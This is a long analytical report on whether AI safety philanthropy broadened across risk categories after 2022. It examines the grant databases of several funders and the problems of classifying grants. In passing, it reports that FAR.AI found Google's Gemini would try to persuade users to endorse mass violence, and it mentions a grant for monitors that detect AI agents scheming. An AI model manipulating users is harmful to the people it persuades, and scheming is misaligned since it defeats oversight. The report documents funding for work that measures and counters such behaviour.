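# Measuring how AI safety grantmaking has shifted between risk categories since 2022

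## The claim that AI safety funding broadened, and what would count as evidence

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field broadly, as any research project that aims to reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI, and argues that people inside the field often speak and act as if it were narrower. Grants fund much of the work outside companies and governments. A small number of philanthropic funders supply a large part of that money, so their choices strongly influence which harms get attention.

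According to a common account, AI safety funders concentrated until about 2022 on technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In this account, they have since moved towards policy, security, the possible moral interests of AI systems, and the effects of AI on power and institutions. Several of the funders publish lists of their grants, so the account can be checked, at least in part.

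### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and, according to Forbes India, recommends almost all the grants made by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, mostly with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants for them to make.

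AI safety funders differ greatly in size. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million for Coefficient Giving, $60 million for Longview, $35 million for SFF and $1.2 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. By those figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for about four fifths of the four funders' giving. A small funder could change its portfolio completely and barely affect the field's totals for each risk category.

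### What people say happened

The most explicit form of the broadening claim is a recommendation. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill urges the effective altruism movement, from which much of this funding grew, to embrace "significantly expanding our cause area focus beyond traditional AI safety". He lists AI welfare, the character of AI systems, AI persuasion, the concentration of power among a few people, and the governance of space. His recommendation is weak evidence that funding has broadened. He describes these areas as neglected, which if anything suggests that little money had reached them when he wrote.

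Some funders have cautiously widened their stated scope. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* names technical safety and governance as the new fund's main focus. The fund will also consider digital sentience and "flourishing futures" (roughly, making the future good as well as survivable), but its managers expect these to be a small minority of grants. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page explains that they anticipate fewer applications in those areas. Other funders already have a wide remit. Manifund describes Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, as focusing within AI safety on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which opened in September 2026, lists power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development alongside loss of control. New funders with broad interests can broaden the field's portfolio without any established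 funder changing its priorities.

The largest funder gives a different account of its own work, in which the kinds of work have broadened but the risks they address are roughly the same. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which Berger and Oehlsen wrote before the funder changed its name, describes a programme that began in 2015 with academic research, new institutions and training. The work they now value, some of which the funder has paid for, includes evaluations of AI models, journalism, safety standards and national policy. But they say the focus on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of control, "hasn't changed since our early days".

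A separate dispute, over what "AI safety" means, is easy to confuse with the one about funding. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* covered it in March 2024. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had argued that making AI safe includes protecting human rights and democracy. Accepting or rejecting that wider definition doesn't show where these funders' money went.

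Some critics think the money missed what mattered most. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* classified 68% of Coefficient Giving's $28 million in technical grants for 2024 as evaluations and benchmarking, which measure what AI systems can do. Its author concluded that very few grants went directly towards making systems aligned or controllable. The author spent only a few hours on the count, worked mostly from grant names and wrote before the year ended. The conclusion is also now dated. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and called it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever.

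People who work on politics complain of a different gap. In *The Flood* (July 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht described the AI safety policy world in Washington as a handful of advocacy organisations with a narrow range of tactical ideas. More money from the same source might not fix this. Coefficient Giving itself has argued that policy groups need varied backers because a group's funding affects its standing, and that a right-of-centre group, for example, benefits from funders who are visibly right of centre.

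Both complaints can be true, since a funder could spend heavily on evaluations and policy research while underfunding alignment methods and advocacy. Totals for "technical" and "governance" grants cannot settle either complaint, because evaluations and alignment methods both count as technical, and policy research and advocacy both count as governance.

### Why 2022

Late 2022 is the usual dividing line because of two events that November. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which reduced funding by ending the grants of its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund. ChatGPT probably raised demand for policy work. Berger and Oehlsen note that governments, especially those of the United States and China, have since begun to prioritise AI competitiveness and access to semiconductors.

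New political openings and the collapse of FTX came at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison has trouble separating their effects. A funder that gave more to governance in 2023 may have been responding to the openings, to the gaps FTX left, or to both. When one funder disappears, the mix of grants across the whole field can also change even if every surviving funder keeps giving as before.

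### Three claims in one

"Funding broadened" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The dollar claim is that the newer categories (governance, security, AI welfare and structural risk) received more money than before. The share claim is that their share of funding grew, meaning their dollars divided by all dollars counted in the same period. The variety claim is that the money spread more evenly across categories. One way to measure variety is the effective number of categories, which is one divided by the sum of the categories' squared shares. With five categories, it equals 5 if each gets a fifth of the money and 1 if one category gets all of it.

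An imaginary fund shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last two rows are alternative futures for the fund.

| | Technical | Governance | Security | AI welfare | Structural | Newer categories: dollars | Newer categories: share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40% | 2.5 |
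| Later year, if technical research surges | 140 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 30% | 2.0 |
| Later year, if governance surges | 60 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 70% | 1.7 |

If funding for technical research surges, every newer category still gets 50% more than it did at the start, so the claim that funding broadened is true in dollar terms. But the newer categories' share falls by ten percentage points because technical research grows faster. The fund would be giving more to AI welfare work, but it would be wrong to say that it had turned away from technical research.

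If governance funding surges, the share claim is true by a wide margin, but the variety claim is false. The fund is slightly more concentrated in governance than it was in its previous top category, and three categories no longer receive any funding.

This matters for actual funders because their totals have grown so fast. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 across technical safety, security and field-building (training, fellowships, events and other support that brings people into the field). It says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Funding for a line of work within that portfolio had to more than double between 2024 and 2025 to keep its share. With growth this fast, the dollar claim will probably hold for any category that a funder has not abandoned, so it is weak evidence of the funder's priorities.

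The share claim is harder to establish because it requires a good record of the whole portfolio, including the newer categories. If the record omits a large technical grant, the newer categories' share looks larger than it is. The variety claim requires the same record and also depends on how the analyst defines the categories. Splitting "technical" into evaluations and everything else raises the effective number of categories even if the grants are unchanged.

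### Five categories, two questions

Technical alignment research, as defined above, includes methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, and attempts to work out what happens inside a model. Governance means research, advice and advocacy on the laws, policies and institutions that steer AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invited projects in policy, law, international coordination, strategic analysis and "technical AI governance", so this category also contains some technical work.

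Security can mean protecting AI systems from theft and tampering or protecting others from attacks made with AI, and each count needs to make clear which meaning it uses. AI welfare is work on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what follows if they do. Unlike in the other categories, the possible victim is the AI.

Structural risk is harm that comes from how AI changes power, the economy or institutions, rather than from one system failing or one person misusing it. *Alignment is not all you need* isolates this risk by supposing that developers have fixed malfunctions, prevented common misuse and solved alignment, and that the whole world deploys only systems that do what their operators intend. The distribution of power among those operators would still be a problem.

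Field-building grants span all five categories, because a fellowship may train people to work on any of them. Anyone counting grants by category has to either assign this money to a category or leave it out.

This list is difficult to use because some of its categories describe the grantee's work and others describe the harm the funder hopes to prevent. "Technical" and "governance" refer to work, while "AI welfare" and "structural risk" refer to harm. "Security" can refer to either, since guarding a model against thieves is a kind of work and an AI-assisted cyberattack is a kind of harm.

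Open Philanthropy's *San José State University AI Research* page lists, among other grants, two to Good Ancestors, an Australian group, that total $582,000 over two years for advocacy of policy measures to mitigate catastrophic risk. This work is plainly governance, but the catastrophes that worry the funder include people losing control of advanced AI, which much alignment research also aims to prevent. If a funder moved a dollar from an alignment laboratory to Good Ancestors, a count by category would show a shift from technical research to governance, even though the funder might still be worried about the same risk.

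Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* places jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment in a single research topic. Jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, belong mostly with misuse. Money could move from misalignment to misuse within that topic, and every dollar would still count as technical.

Older grants may already have addressed the newer risks. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers the years before 2022, says that its grantees gave advice and training on great-power competition over technology, and cites its support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Wilson Center. Competition between states is close to the centre of what people now call structural risk. An analyst who classifies those early grants as governance and a similar 2025 grant as structural risk will find a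 shift that results from the change in classification.

The words used to describe this work have changed. *Alignment and Safety, part one* describes a researcher who claimed to do "just" alignment and none of that crazy safety stuff, and says that five years earlier the same person might have claimed to do just safety and none of that crazy alignment stuff. Sorting grants by the words in their titles while usage is shifting therefore risks measuring which terms were in fashion rather than what was funded.

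A rise in governance's share would be good evidence that funders changed the kind of work they pay for, but much weaker evidence that they changed their minds about which risks matter. To show the latter, we would need to know each grant's purpose, and the published descriptions often give little detail. For instance, Coefficient Giving gave San José State University $39,000 for research on "AI forecasting and AI governance", within a focus area called potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. A reader can tell from this what kind of work the grant funded, but not which risk the research was meant to reduce.

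## The public grant records and what each contains

No funder or regulator keeps a single list of AI safety grants, so anyone testing the broadening claim has to assemble one. The main source is Coefficient Giving, which keeps a separate database for each of its funds (*Our Process for Publishing Grants*). SFF posts the results of each grant round, and EA Funds lists the grants of the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund, which also writes a funder bulletin, runs a platform for small public grants. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, posts a list of its grants each year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announces grants from its AI Safety Fund in batches.

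The dollar figures in these records don't all mean the same thing, so adding them together mixes promises with payments. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists grants "we have recommended", and Open Philanthropy used the same words at the top of its old database. A recommendation is advice to whoever holds the money, and it can still change or fall through. Coefficient Giving usually enters the full amount of a multi-year grant at once, so in practice its figures are close to commitments. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts dollars "deployed", and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* refers to money that grantees "have received".

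The table compares the six records. Its details on SFF and FLI come mainly from Manifund's bulletin.

| Record | What an entry shows | Years | Funder's own labels | Updates | Meaning of amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Title, recipient, label, amount, date | 2012 onwards | Focus areas, later replaced by funds | Usually within a few months; later edits | Recommended; multi-year sums entered whole |
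| SFF | Recipient and amount, by round | 2019 onwards | Round; in 2026 also a track | After each round; later revisions | Recommended |
| EA Funds (Long-Term Future Fund) | Grantee, project summary, fund, amount, date | 2017 onwards | Name of the fund only | By quarter; late additions | Recommended |
| Manifund regranting | Month, regrantor, project, amount, often the reasoning | 2023 onwards | Cause labels, sometimes several per project | Live page, arranged by quarter | Deployed |
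| FLI | Recipient and amount | One list per year | Year | The 2025 list appeared in July 2026 | Awarded |
| AI Safety Fund | Recipient and project title; one total per batch | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | Topics of the calls for proposals | In batches, the latest in December 2025 | Received |

None of the six sorts its grants into the five categories that the broadening claim is about.

### What Coefficient Giving publishes

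Coefficient Giving says its databases contain "the vast majority" of its grants. It omits a grant when publication could threaten the grantee's safety or privacy, or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Open Philanthropy's earlier policy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gave the example of grantees working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use details of their work to prepare to counter them. By that reasoning, a grant to an advocacy group is more likely to be missing than one to a university laboratory, so the omitted grants may not be spread evenly across risk categories.

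Other grants are missing only temporarily. Entries usually appear within a few months, but the funder sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement, and the earlier policy also mentioned a backlog. Several of the largest recent grants, including the one to Resolution, were still missing in November 2026.

From 2012 until mid-2025, most grants had a page that briefly summarized the grantee's work. Grants made since then generally have only a database entry, so an analyst knows least about the newest grants, which would show any recent shift.

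Counting grants is less reliable than adding up dollars. Some entries combine several similar grants, as Open Philanthropy did with its fellowships for university organisers. Since 2023 the funder has also kept most individuals' names off its grant pages, and it removed some names from older pages. This makes it hard to tell whether a recipient also received money from another funder, such as the Long-Term Future Fund.

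### From focus areas to funds

Open Philanthropy's old database sorted grants by focus area. Most of the AI safety work was under two labels, "potential risks from advanced AI" and "global catastrophic risks capacity building". The team behind the capacity-building label was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. Coefficient Giving now sorts grants by fund. The nearest equivalents to the two labels are the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund.

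The capacity-building area and the GCR Opportunities Fund overlap, but their totals don't match. The old focus-area page listed more than 1,310 grants and over $500 million. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists more than 250 grants and over $400 million. Combining entries might explain much of the drop in the grant count, but it wouldn't lower the dollar total. Some grants probably moved to other funds, though both dollar figures are rounded minimums and the two pages date from different times.

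The relabelling also applied to old grants. The Longterm Wiki, a website that copies grant records from several funders, has an entry titled *AI Safety Support* for research by Owain Evans on whether machine learning models have situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what they are and what situation they are in. The entry starts with the new fund's name, followed by a description that still puts the grant in the old focus area. The description gives a total of $408,971 for three grants, while the entry's headline amount, after an update in September 2025, is $444,000. An analyst who combined an old download with a new one could find the same money under two labels and with two different amounts.

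A filter on the AI label also misses grants that are obviously about AI. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine learning engineering. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records that Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for it in January 2025. The description gives the purpose as helping people contribute "directly to AI alignment in technical roles", but Open Philanthropy filed the grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, so anyone who keeps only the database's AI rows will lose it.

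ARENA is not a one-off. A screen of 25 grants from Open Philanthropy's old database, showing entries from around the start of 2025, gives a rough sense of the problem:

| Grant | Amount | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology, AI trends research | $3,600,000 | Advanced AI |
| Good Ancestors Policy, advocacy | $580,236 | Advanced AI |
| Training for Good, operating costs and a European tech policy fellowship | $461,069 | Advanced AI |
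| ERA, AI fellowships | $2,344,072 | Capacity building |
| Cambridge AI Safety Hub, operating costs | $209,765 | Capacity building |

Filtering by the AI label finds $4.64 million of the money in these five grants and misses $2.55 million, or over a third. The sample is tiny, so the fraction could be quite different in the full database. Still, the label is a poor guide to the kind of work, since ERA and Training for Good both received money for fellowships but have different labels. The labels probably reflect which team made the grant rather than carelessness.

 

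The same screen lists a study of the macroeconomic effects of cash transfers under "Forecasting". Open Philanthropy also classified a $200,000 grant for an AI safety conference run by Epistea as capacity building.

Counting the whole GCR Opportunities Fund overstates AI safety giving, because the fund also pays for biosecurity careers and the effective altruism movement in general. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving in 2025 is the sum of $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and all $85.0 million from GCR Opportunities. Including the second fund raises the total by about a quarter.

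Some grants can't be split by cause using the public entry alone. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended almost $16 million for Longview Philanthropy's operating costs, again under capacity building. Longview works on nuclear weapons as well as AI, and the entry gives no breakdown.

### Entries that change after publication

In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the published 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Late posting can't explain the drop because it only adds money. Manifund, which noticed the drop, infers that Coefficient Giving re-dates or reclassifies grants as well as adding them. A 12% change in a finished year's total is large enough to affect trends, and a single re-dated grant could reverse the apparent trend in a small category.

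A grant's recorded amount can also change while its title stays the same. The old database lists the Cambridge AI Safety Hub grant at $209,765. A later version of its page lists £298,384, "approximately $589,903", and mentions an update in May 2025. Those two later figures imply an exchange rate of $1.98 to the pound, whereas the ARENA entry implies $1.23. The dollar figure almost tripled, rising by $380,138, which equals £298,384 at about $1.27 to the pound. The funder may therefore have added a top-up to the dollar total but reported only the top-up in sterling.

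Other edits are trivial. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* reproduces an entry that Open Philanthropy changed because $700 was returned from a scholarship programme. A fresh download shows only the current values, so analysts can't tell from it whether an edit was small or large. Two careful analysts who download the data on different days can get different totals for the same year, and neither can check the other's work without a saved copy.

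### The smaller funders' records

SFF recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025. Its main round for 2026 came to $63.13 million across 115 grants, down from the $64.58 million it first announced. SFF warns that details may still change. In October 2026 it withdrew one published recommendation, and the recipient no longer appears on the list. The current list therefore also omits a fast grant he had already received.

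The EA Funds database held 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across its four funds. Anyone can filter the grants by fund, date, grantee and size, and download the data as a spreadsheet. The fund's name is weak evidence of which risk a grant addressed, since the Long-Term Future Fund also supported work on pandemics and other dangers.

Manifund found 700 Long-Term Future Fund grants worth $30.6 million in the database, while EA Funds' own payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The database is missing about 15% of the grants and 14% of the money. Private grants may account for much of this gap. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* states that the successor fund will leave private grants out of the database but include them in aggregate reports.

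The two Long-Term Future Fund totals match for 2025, at 20 grants and $1,156,340, and differ by only five grants for 2026, so nearly all the missing grants must date from before 2025. Comparing 2022 with 2025 would therefore mean comparing a year that may be missing grants with a complete one. The newest quarters can also be incomplete because some grants are entered late. In October 2026, seven late entries from the first quarter more than doubled the fund's recorded total for the year, from $0.3 million to $0.69 million.

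Manifund's regranting programme gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who choose the grants. It has run every year since 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The record covers only 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, but many regrantors explain in writing why they gave. An analyst can therefore often learn which risk a grant was meant to reduce, which is rarely possible from Coefficient Giving's bare entries.

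Manifund's "2025" cycle runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and about $840,000 of its $2.0 million went out in calendar 2026. That includes all $365,000 for the cycle's largest grantee, the research group Forethought. Projects can also carry several cause labels. Longterm Wiki's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026* lists a $30,000 Manifund project under technical AI safety, AI governance and global catastrophic risks, so adding up money by label would count that project three times.

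FLI's list for 2025 has eight grants totalling $7.08 million. Two grants make up 60% of that total, $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. With so few grants, how one recipient is classified can change FLI's whole profile for the year.

The AI Safety Fund's record is the hardest to use. The Frontier Model Forum named 11 grantees that together received more than $5 million, but didn't say how much each one received. They include Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the California Institute of Technology, for detecting biological threats with AI. An analyst can count these projects by topic but can't work out how the money was divided among them.

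The FTX Future Fund needs separate treatment because it made grants only in 2022. Its website is offline, but a copy of its grants database survives. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. He warns that this could be too high if many of the grants never reached the recipients. He also leaves out later grants, many of which had to be returned in the bankruptcy. Including the fund raises the 2022 total and changes that year's mix of grants.

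### Databases that combine funders

*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that combines data from the main effective altruism funders that publish their grants or totals. A script refreshes it in seconds. The site relies entirely on the funders' own data, so it saves an analyst a lot of work but doesn't fill any gaps in that data.

Manifund's Trace, which launched in August 2026, supplements funders' lists with tax filings, archived pages and disclosures by recipients. *Announcing Trace* gave its size as $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, over 4,500 grants and more than 700 funders. By 1 November, Trace had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. It shows when each source was last updated, and anyone can download the data.

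For funders that don't report their giving, Trace includes estimates, which Manifund calls its "best guesses". These can be a large part of a funder's total. Trace lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for time-sensitive grants, but itemises only 9% of it. Such an estimate helps in measuring the size of the field but is little use for working out its composition.

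Trace breaks grants down by cause area, which is close to the data needed to test the broadening claim. But AI systems assign most of the tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Manifund also imported grants for animal welfare and other causes, so the full download has to be filtered before it can serve as an AI safety dataset. In a count of shifts between categories, Trace is more useful for finding missing grants than as a source of ready-made shares.

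Tax filings offer a partial check on these records. American non-profits file an annual return, Form 990, in which foundations list their grants. The filings name the organisation that paid, which may not be the one that chose the grant. For example, Grantable, a company that sells grant-search software, has a page titled *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc* on the American arm of a charity that has housed many effective altruism projects. The page lists $75.0 million in grants received between 2022 and 2024, including $45.4 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $22.1 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

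These filings may not name Coefficient Giving, even when it recommended the grant. Community foundations also pay out money for many donors, so the total can't be attributed to any one donor from the filing alone. Filings also appear late, so they are more useful for checking grants from 2022 or 2023 than from 2026. Their main value is that they can reveal payments a funder chose not to publish.

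### Two counts across funders

McAleese used these records to estimate how much the whole field spent. He counted work on risks from advanced AI and excluded topics such as fairness, privacy and effects on jobs. For the largest funders he added up their published grants by year, and for the others he used announcements or estimates. His update of January 2025 gives the following figures for 2024:

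| Source | AI safety funding in 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| SFF | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| FLI | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| Total | 111.2 |

Open Philanthropy's share is 57%, much lower than its share of the four funders compared earlier, partly because McAleese includes a government agency and a company. He estimated FLI's 2024 figure from the programmes it had announced, because it had not yet published its grants for that year. He also notes that Open Philanthropy's yearly totals fluctuate because of large multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which is counted in 2021.

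The count now looks far too low. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, more than two and a half times McAleese's, and its description doesn't mention governance. Late and unpublished entries probably explain part of the gap, and AI grants under other labels may explain more. There is a similar gap for SFF. McAleese had $19.86 million for all its 2024 grants, AI or not, while SFF's homepage now shows $41 million for that year, though the two figures may cover different sets of grants. McAleese's total reflects the public record as of January 2025, and because he gives no breakdown by risk category, it can't be used to test the share claim directly.

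In 2025, Jacco Rubens examined effective altruism funding as a whole. He updated a 2022 tally with newer grant data, converted everything to 2025 dollars and mostly kept the funders' own labels. Because the 2025 records were incomplete, he estimated how much of the year each one covered and scaled it up to a full year. For GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, he doubled the total for grants up to June.

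At first he concluded that funding had fallen steadily since 2022. Readers then pointed him to more funders, and to an estimate that Open Philanthropy's database might lack up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. After he added this information, the decline disappeared, and he withdrew some of his conclusions. He also warned that the new figures for 2024 and 2025 were not comparable with those for earlier years, because only the recent ones included unpublished grants.

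Rubens also made a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's giving on long-term risks. It showed more money going to AI than in the previous five years or so, and about the same going to other areas. Because it compares AI with areas such as pandemics, it doesn't show whether the mix within AI safety changed.

Both analysts had to deal with regranting, where one funder gives money to another that passes it on. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund granted $6.67 million that year. Adding the two gives $9.77 million, although the final recipients got only $6.67 million. McAleese avoided this by removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund. Rubens removed overlaps between Open Philanthropy and GiveWell by hand. The earlier tally had apparently dropped every GiveWell grant with Open Philanthropy among its donors, which would also have removed the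 other donors' contributions.

When a recipient passes grant money on to other projects, it is usually better for a study of risk categories to leave out the first grant and count the later ones. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* records $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave to one of EA Funds' funds in 2021 to pass on to other projects. The entry is labelled capacity building, so an analyst who keeps it will count all of the money as field-building, whatever it eventually paid for.

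This rule fails when the recipient keeps part of the money. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, received a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025. By November 2026 it had made about $9.15 million in grants of its own, nearly all of them that year. Dropping the original grant would leave out the money that paid for courses and staff, but counting it in full alongside BlueDot's own grants would count some dollars twice. BlueDot also has other donors, and its published running totals don't show whose money funded which grants, so an outsider can only estimate how much to subtract.

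## Deciding which category a grant belongs to

An analyst can classify a grant by the funder's programme, the recipient or the stated purpose, and these methods often give different results. In April 2024, Coefficient Giving recommended $2.16 million over three years for general support of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical research on AI safety and also runs events and a shared office in Berkeley. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists the grant under capacity building, so it counts as field-building if classified by programme. It counts as technical research if classified by recipient, because that is FAR.AI's main work. The stated purpose doesn't place it in any category, because general support can pay for anything the organisation does.

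The programme is the least reliable of the three. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records an earlier grant of $625,000, also for general support, under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also filed one grant for the office, of $280,000, under the AI label and another, of $1.7 million in 2024, under capacity building. Anyone sorting by programme would think the funder had moved from AI research to field-building, when it was paying the same organisation for the same things.

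Sorting by recipient is quick and consistent because one decision covers every grant to an organisation. But it would count funding for FAR.AI's events and outreach as technical research, and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* reports that $6.65 million went to that work. Organisations also change. FAR.AI announced a governance division in January 2026, and relabelling it as a mixed organisation would also recategorise grants made years before that division existed.

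The stated purpose is the closest of the three to what the money bought, so it should come first. It works less well for large grants, which often have several purposes and no published budget.

### The FAR.AI grant of 2025

In September 2025, Coefficient Giving recommended $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI. According to the description in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, the money will enlarge the technical team, "including launching a technical internship and fellowship program", and pay for a governance team and related costs. The description doesn't list the amount for each part.

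The wording allows two versions of an equal split. The internship and fellowship programme can be a third item beside the two teams, or it can be part of the technical team's expansion, which is how the sentence reads. With the related costs spread in proportion, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Technical | Governance | Field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | $28,675,000 | $0 | $0 |
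| Equal split, three parts | $9,558,333 | $9,558,333 | $9,558,333 |
| Equal split, two parts | $14,337,500 | $14,337,500 | $0 |
| All field-building | $0 | $0 | $28,675,000 |

Depending on this one classification decision, governance is credited with anywhere from nothing to $14.3 million. Manifund puts the Navigating Transformative AI Fund at $324.3 million in 2025, so the decision can change governance's share of the fund by more than four percentage points.

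FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), describes plans to grow the technical team from 15 people to more than 30, train at least 20 fellows a year, start the governance division and hold three alignment workshops a year instead of two. These plans make technical research the most likely main purpose of the September grant, but the announcement covers several funders' money and gives no budget for any part. The workshops probably belong to the separate events grant, so an analyst who assumed the September grant paid for all four plans would risk counting field-building twice.

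The case for classifying the entire grant as field-building is weak. It rests mostly on the grant's title, which mentions both research and field-building. Expanding a research team does bring people into the field, but by that logic almost any grant that pays for hiring would be field-building.

Splitting a mixed grant equally assumes that a governance team that didn't yet exist would cost as much as doubling an established research team. Classifying each grant by its main purpose is better for headline figures, but it undercounts whichever category tends to be the smaller part of mixed grants, which here is governance. Analysts can check how much this matters by splitting the largest mixed grants equally and seeing whether the trend still holds.

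The funder may know how this grant was really divided between categories. Some grant-management software can record such a division. GivingData's *Percentage Coding* explains how users can allocate percentages of a grant across several programme areas. If Coefficient Giving keeps such figures, publishing them would show how to divide this grant and many others.

### The other hard cases

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen. Building them is technical work, but governments are among the main users. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites the funder's support for Cybench, which tests cyber capabilities, and LAB-Bench, which tests biological ones, and says national AI safety institutes have adopted them. Some evaluations are tied even more closely to policy. Founders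 Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the charity's $500,000 grant to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU AI Office needs to enforce the EU's AI Act.

To classify a grant, it helps to ask whether the work would still be worth doing if no law, standard or agreement called for it. Evaluations usually would be. Founders Pledge reports that after FAR.AI showed Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Evaluations should therefore count as technical. But the technical total then won't show any move from alignment methods to tests, so a sub-code should separate the two, as the 2024 count based mostly on grant names did.

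Work on verification, meaning ways to check that a company or country is keeping to a rule, usually counts as governance, even if engineers do it, because the tools have little use without a rule to enforce. For example, FAR.AI's governance division plans to develop methods for verifying what AI developers claim about safety, and Coefficient Giving has funded two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, to study enforcement mechanisms built into chips. Including this work makes governance a more mixed category, so a rise in its share could come from chip research rather than policy advice or advocacy.

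Coders also have to look beyond keywords, because a keyword search could easily group grants that belong in different categories. Coefficient Giving funded Theorem, a research non-profit that later became a company, to work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code does what its designers specified. That grant belongs in the technical category. RAND's research on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) belongs under security.

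A grant for a training programme counts as field-building if it mainly pays for learning, contacts or a place to work. MATS, for instance, pairs early-career researchers with mentors in both technical research and governance. Dividing such a grant by field is usually guesswork. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* describes $1.8 million for events and outreach to help build "the fields of AI safety research and governance", without giving the split between them. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, has a similar rule in its manual for coding grant abstracts (NIH, 2022). Coders don't apply the codes for a study's subject to aims about building research capacity.

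Some grants are hard to classify. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $2.4 million in 2024 for the research expenses of independent researchers whom Ethan Perez would mentor. Mentoring is a form of training, but the stated purpose is research, so the grant counts as technical. ARENA trains people specifically for technical alignment jobs, yet under the field-building rule none of its funding would count as technical. If a funder moved from paying alignment researchers to training new ones, its technical share would fall even though its interest in alignment hadn't. Coders should therefore note which field a training grant serves whenever the description names one, so that others can redo the count with those grants moved to that field's category.

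For general support, the best available evidence is what the recipient mostly did in the year of the award. Under this rule, FAR.AI's 2022 grant is technical. If no activity clearly made up more than half of the recipient's work, the grant should go into an "unallocated" category. This category could end up holding too many of the grants. *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data* (Carter, Sherbon and Viney, 2016) describes a scheme that British health funders have used since 2004. In the first analysis, the category for research relevant to all diseases was the largest, with 25% of the money, ahead of cancer with 20%. Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?* explains that many grants end up there because no other category fits them.

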